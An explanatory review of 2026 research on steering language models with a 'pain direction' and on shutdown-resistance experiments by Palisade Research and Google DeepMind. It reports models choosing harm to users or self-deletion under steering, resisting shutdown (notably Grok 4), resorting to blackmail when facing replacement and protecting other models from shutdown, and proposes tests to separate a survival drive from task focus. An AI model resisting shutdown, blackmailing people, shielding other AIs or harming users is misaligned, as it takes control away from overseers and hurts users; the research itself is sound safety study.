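In September 2026, McRae reported in *Some AI models will hurt you to make their pain go away* on *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), a study in which steered models seemed to accept harm to a user in return for relief. After further tests, Tagliabue and colleagues no longer think the models were seeking relief.

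The researchers began with 200 sentences. Half described physical injury, grief, humiliation, repeated failure or being forced to act against one's values. The other half described fear, other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or nothing emotional. The researchers subtracted each model's average numbers for the second half from those for the first, then removed patterns common in the second half. This way, they found a "pain direction" in 25 models from five families.

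The main experiment used three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. When asked about pain, these models normally deny that an AI can feel any, so the researchers first trained them to stop doing this. They then added the pain direction while the model chose between two buttons. According to the prompt, one button relieved the model's pain but did some harm, and the other did nothing. The buttons were only descriptions, so no user lost anything.

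The table shows how often the two larger models chose the harmful button first. The middle column gives the result when the researchers added a random direction of the same size.

| Model and harm | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion: deletes the user's files | 0% | 21% | 30% |
| 32 billion: zaps the user | 2% | 34% | 52% |
| 32 billion: deletes photos of the user's children | 0% | 15% | 55% |
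| 72 billion: deletes the user's files | 0% | 28% | 56% |
| 72 billion: zaps the user | 1% | 42% | 67% |
| 72 billion: deletes photos of the user's children | 0% | 33% | 71% |

Much of the effect comes from disturbing the model in any direction, though the pain direction had a larger effect than a random one. The smallest model often chose harm even without steering, so its results are harder to interpret.

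The strongest evidence for relief-seeking was that the 32-billion-parameter model usually stopped pressing the button once it worked. The button turned off the steering in some trials and left it on in others. After choosing the button that deleted the photos, the model pressed it again in 24 per cent of trials when the steering had turned off and 94 per cent when it had not.

Later tests suggested a simpler explanation, that turning off the steering returned the model to its normal behaviour, in which it hardly ever chooses harm. With random steering, the difference between fake and real relief was almost as large as with pain steering, 52 percentage points compared with 58. When a relief button did no harm, the 32-billion-parameter model chose it in 56 per cent of trials under the pain direction and 86 per cent without steering. A model trying to end its pain should have chosen the button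 more often under the pain direction than without steering.

The researchers also offered harmful buttons that promised no relief. The table gives the results for the 32-billion model.

| What the model chose | Alternative on offer | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the user's photos | Doing nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Deleting the user's photos | Turning on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
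| Deleting its own weights | Turning on a lamp | 88% | 36% | 15% | 15% | 1% |
| Giving a false answer | Giving an accurate one | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ending the conversation | Carrying on with it | 4% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model's weights are the numbers that training has adjusted, so deleting them would destroy the model. The pain direction therefore made the model choose its own destruction, whereas pain makes Kuehn and Haddadin's robot arm pull away from the source. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the model's state might resemble the passivity of animals that have learned they can't escape a shock. They also consider that steering may overload the model's decisions or make it play a character in pain. They made the comparison with passive animals after their tests failed to find relief-seeking, so it needs a new test.

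The researchers also note limits to the result. At half the original steering strength, most choices hardly changed, and at one and a half times the original strength, they depended on which button the prompt listed first. The harm results come from a single family of models with extra training, and the researchers do not claim that the models feel anything.

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) addresses one of these cautions. With or without the extra training, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the photos instead of turning on a lamp in 80 to 83 per cent of trials when steered with the pain direction. When Ferrara asked steered models what had changed in them, the 32-billion-parameter model never named pain in 2,880 trials, although a simple statistical classifier could tell pain from sadness in the models' internal numbers with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Asking a model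 about its state is therefore a poor way to find out whether such a state is affecting its choices.

Steering is an artificial intervention, so the researchers also measured the directions in 420 ordinary conversation scenarios. Threats to shut the model down raised the fear reading to 0.70 standard deviations above average and the pain reading to only 0.23. The model thus represents shutdown as a threat, as a reader of human stories might. But in the button tests, the fear direction had little effect on harmful choices, and none of those choices involved resisting a shutdown.

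A different negative state does seem to prompt something like relief-seeking. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) gave a model tools to steer itself. The model regularly removed a negative state they imposed, but did not tend to give itself a positive one. In related tests of how such hidden states affect choices, the effect was nearly absent in a base model, which has only learned to predict text. It emerged during direct preference optimisation, a training stage in which a model learns to favour answers that people or other models have rated more highly. If this holds more widely, human text may supply the emotional patterns, and later training may connect them to choices.

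### What the shutdown tests mean

In experiments, some language models, including one directing a robot, have acted to stay on even when instructed to allow a shutdown. Researchers at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, think unfinished work is part of the reason. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Behaviour varied greatly between models and depended on how strongly and clearly the instructions asked them to allow the shutdown.

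In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team attributes apparent self-preservation to conflicting instructions. In the team's tests, a model receives maths problems one at a time and has to submit all its answers at the end. Partway through, a message warns that asking for the next problem will shut the machine down, so the model can't both accept the shutdown and finish the task. The team ran each version of the test 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

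| Version of the test | Accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

For the first figure, the team counted any response except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even an attempt to hand in answers early. The model therefore did not necessarily resist shutdown in all of the other 93 per cent of runs. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also accepted shutdown every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, o4-mini resisted in about 15 of 100 runs under Palisade's wording and in none of 100 when the instructions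 put shutdown first.

Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, and zero in 100 with up to about 3 per cent. The team accepts that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a modified test. In its written reasoning, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it had no advance instruction and didn't accept shutdown at once. With an advance instruction, it did so in 89 per cent of the remaining failures, so some of the apparent resistance may have been an attempt to solve a puzzle.

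Misunderstanding is a weak explanation for Grok 4's resistance to shutdown in Palisade's tests. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade also told models that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Resistance mostly fell, but Grok 4's rose from 93 to 97 per cent. Google DeepMind found that Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than its own, which may explain why o3 still resisted in Palisade's tests, but Google DeepMind did not test Grok 4.

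The earlier instructions may not have been very ambiguous either. BlueDot's version of Palisade's prompt included a request to allow shutdown "even if you have not completed the task", which most people would understand. A model that continues anyway may be giving the task too much weight rather than misreading the request.

Commenters on Google DeepMind's post disagree about what its findings imply. One argues that the model recognised that a shutdown would get in the way of its goal, as the theory of instrumental self-preservation predicts, and that clear instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. He expects the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubts that they can write an instruction against every unwanted shortcut. Another accepts that the model reasoned this way about one task, but sees no evidence that training has given it a general tendency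 to preserve itself. The tests support this narrower claim, but good behaviour by Gemini 2.5 Pro can't settle the first commenter's concern about future models.

Conflicting instructions don't easily explain two other findings. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* notes that in Anthropic's tests, models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even without a conflict over goals. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) quotes a researcher saying that models protected other models from shutdown although her team's prompts didn't stress finishing a task. The first finding is a better hint of self-preservation, but threatened replacement is also a familiar plot, which the models may have followed.

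### Telling the explanations apart

A survival drive should make a model protect its own operation even when doing so doesn't help with its task. The next table lists what each explanation predicts. The last two tests in it are suggestions.

| Test | The model misunderstands the instructions | The model puts finishing the task first | The model has a survival drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instructions put shutdown first | Accepts shutdown | May resist | May resist |
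| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Resists |
| The operator clearly cancels the task but leaves the model on | Stops work | Tries to continue | Stops work |
| The task succeeds only if the model shuts down | Accepts shutdown | Accepts shutdown | Resists |

Google DeepMind ran the first two tests, and all three models accepted shutdown every time. This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in those models under those conditions. Cancelling the task would be an especially informative test for Grok 4. If it resisted cancellation as much as shutdown, the task would be the likely cause. If it gave up the task easily but still blocked shutdown, a survival drive would be more likely.

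A weak preference for staying on is harder to detect because a clear instruction can hide it. Suppose staying on is worth 1 to a model and following the instruction is worth 20. The model will accept every shutdown, even if the experimenters threaten to replace it. To find the preference, they would have to remove everything else at stake. They could offer two equally good ways to finish a task, one that leaves the model running and one that shuts it down, and state that either is fine. A model with no preference should choose each about half the time. In 1,000 trials, its result would rarely differ from 50 per cent by more than about 3 percentage points, so choosing to stay on 55 per cent of the time would suggest a mild preference.

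The experimenters would need to vary the order of the options and use both dull wording ("the process ends") and dramatic wording ("you will die"). If the preference appeared only with the dramatic wording, the model would probably be continuing a human story. They should also run a version in which the choice affects some other program. A model that keeps any program running may just prefer options that sound less destructive.

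To find out where a preference came from, researchers could repeat the test at each stage of training. A preference already present in the base model would probably come from human text, while one that appeared only after reinforcement learning on long tasks would more likely come from that training. Researchers could also train some copies of a model on stories whose characters fight death and others on stories whose characters accept it calmly, as *Story Imprinting* did with other traits, and see whether the copies respond differently to shutdown.

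What developers should do depends on the cause of the behaviour. Clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, and Google DeepMind regards the behaviour it studied as mainly a risk of accidents. If training has taught a model to put finishing tasks above everything else, developers need to reward it for stopping when an operator asks. If the behaviour comes from human stories, they need to give the assistant character a different attitude to being switched off.
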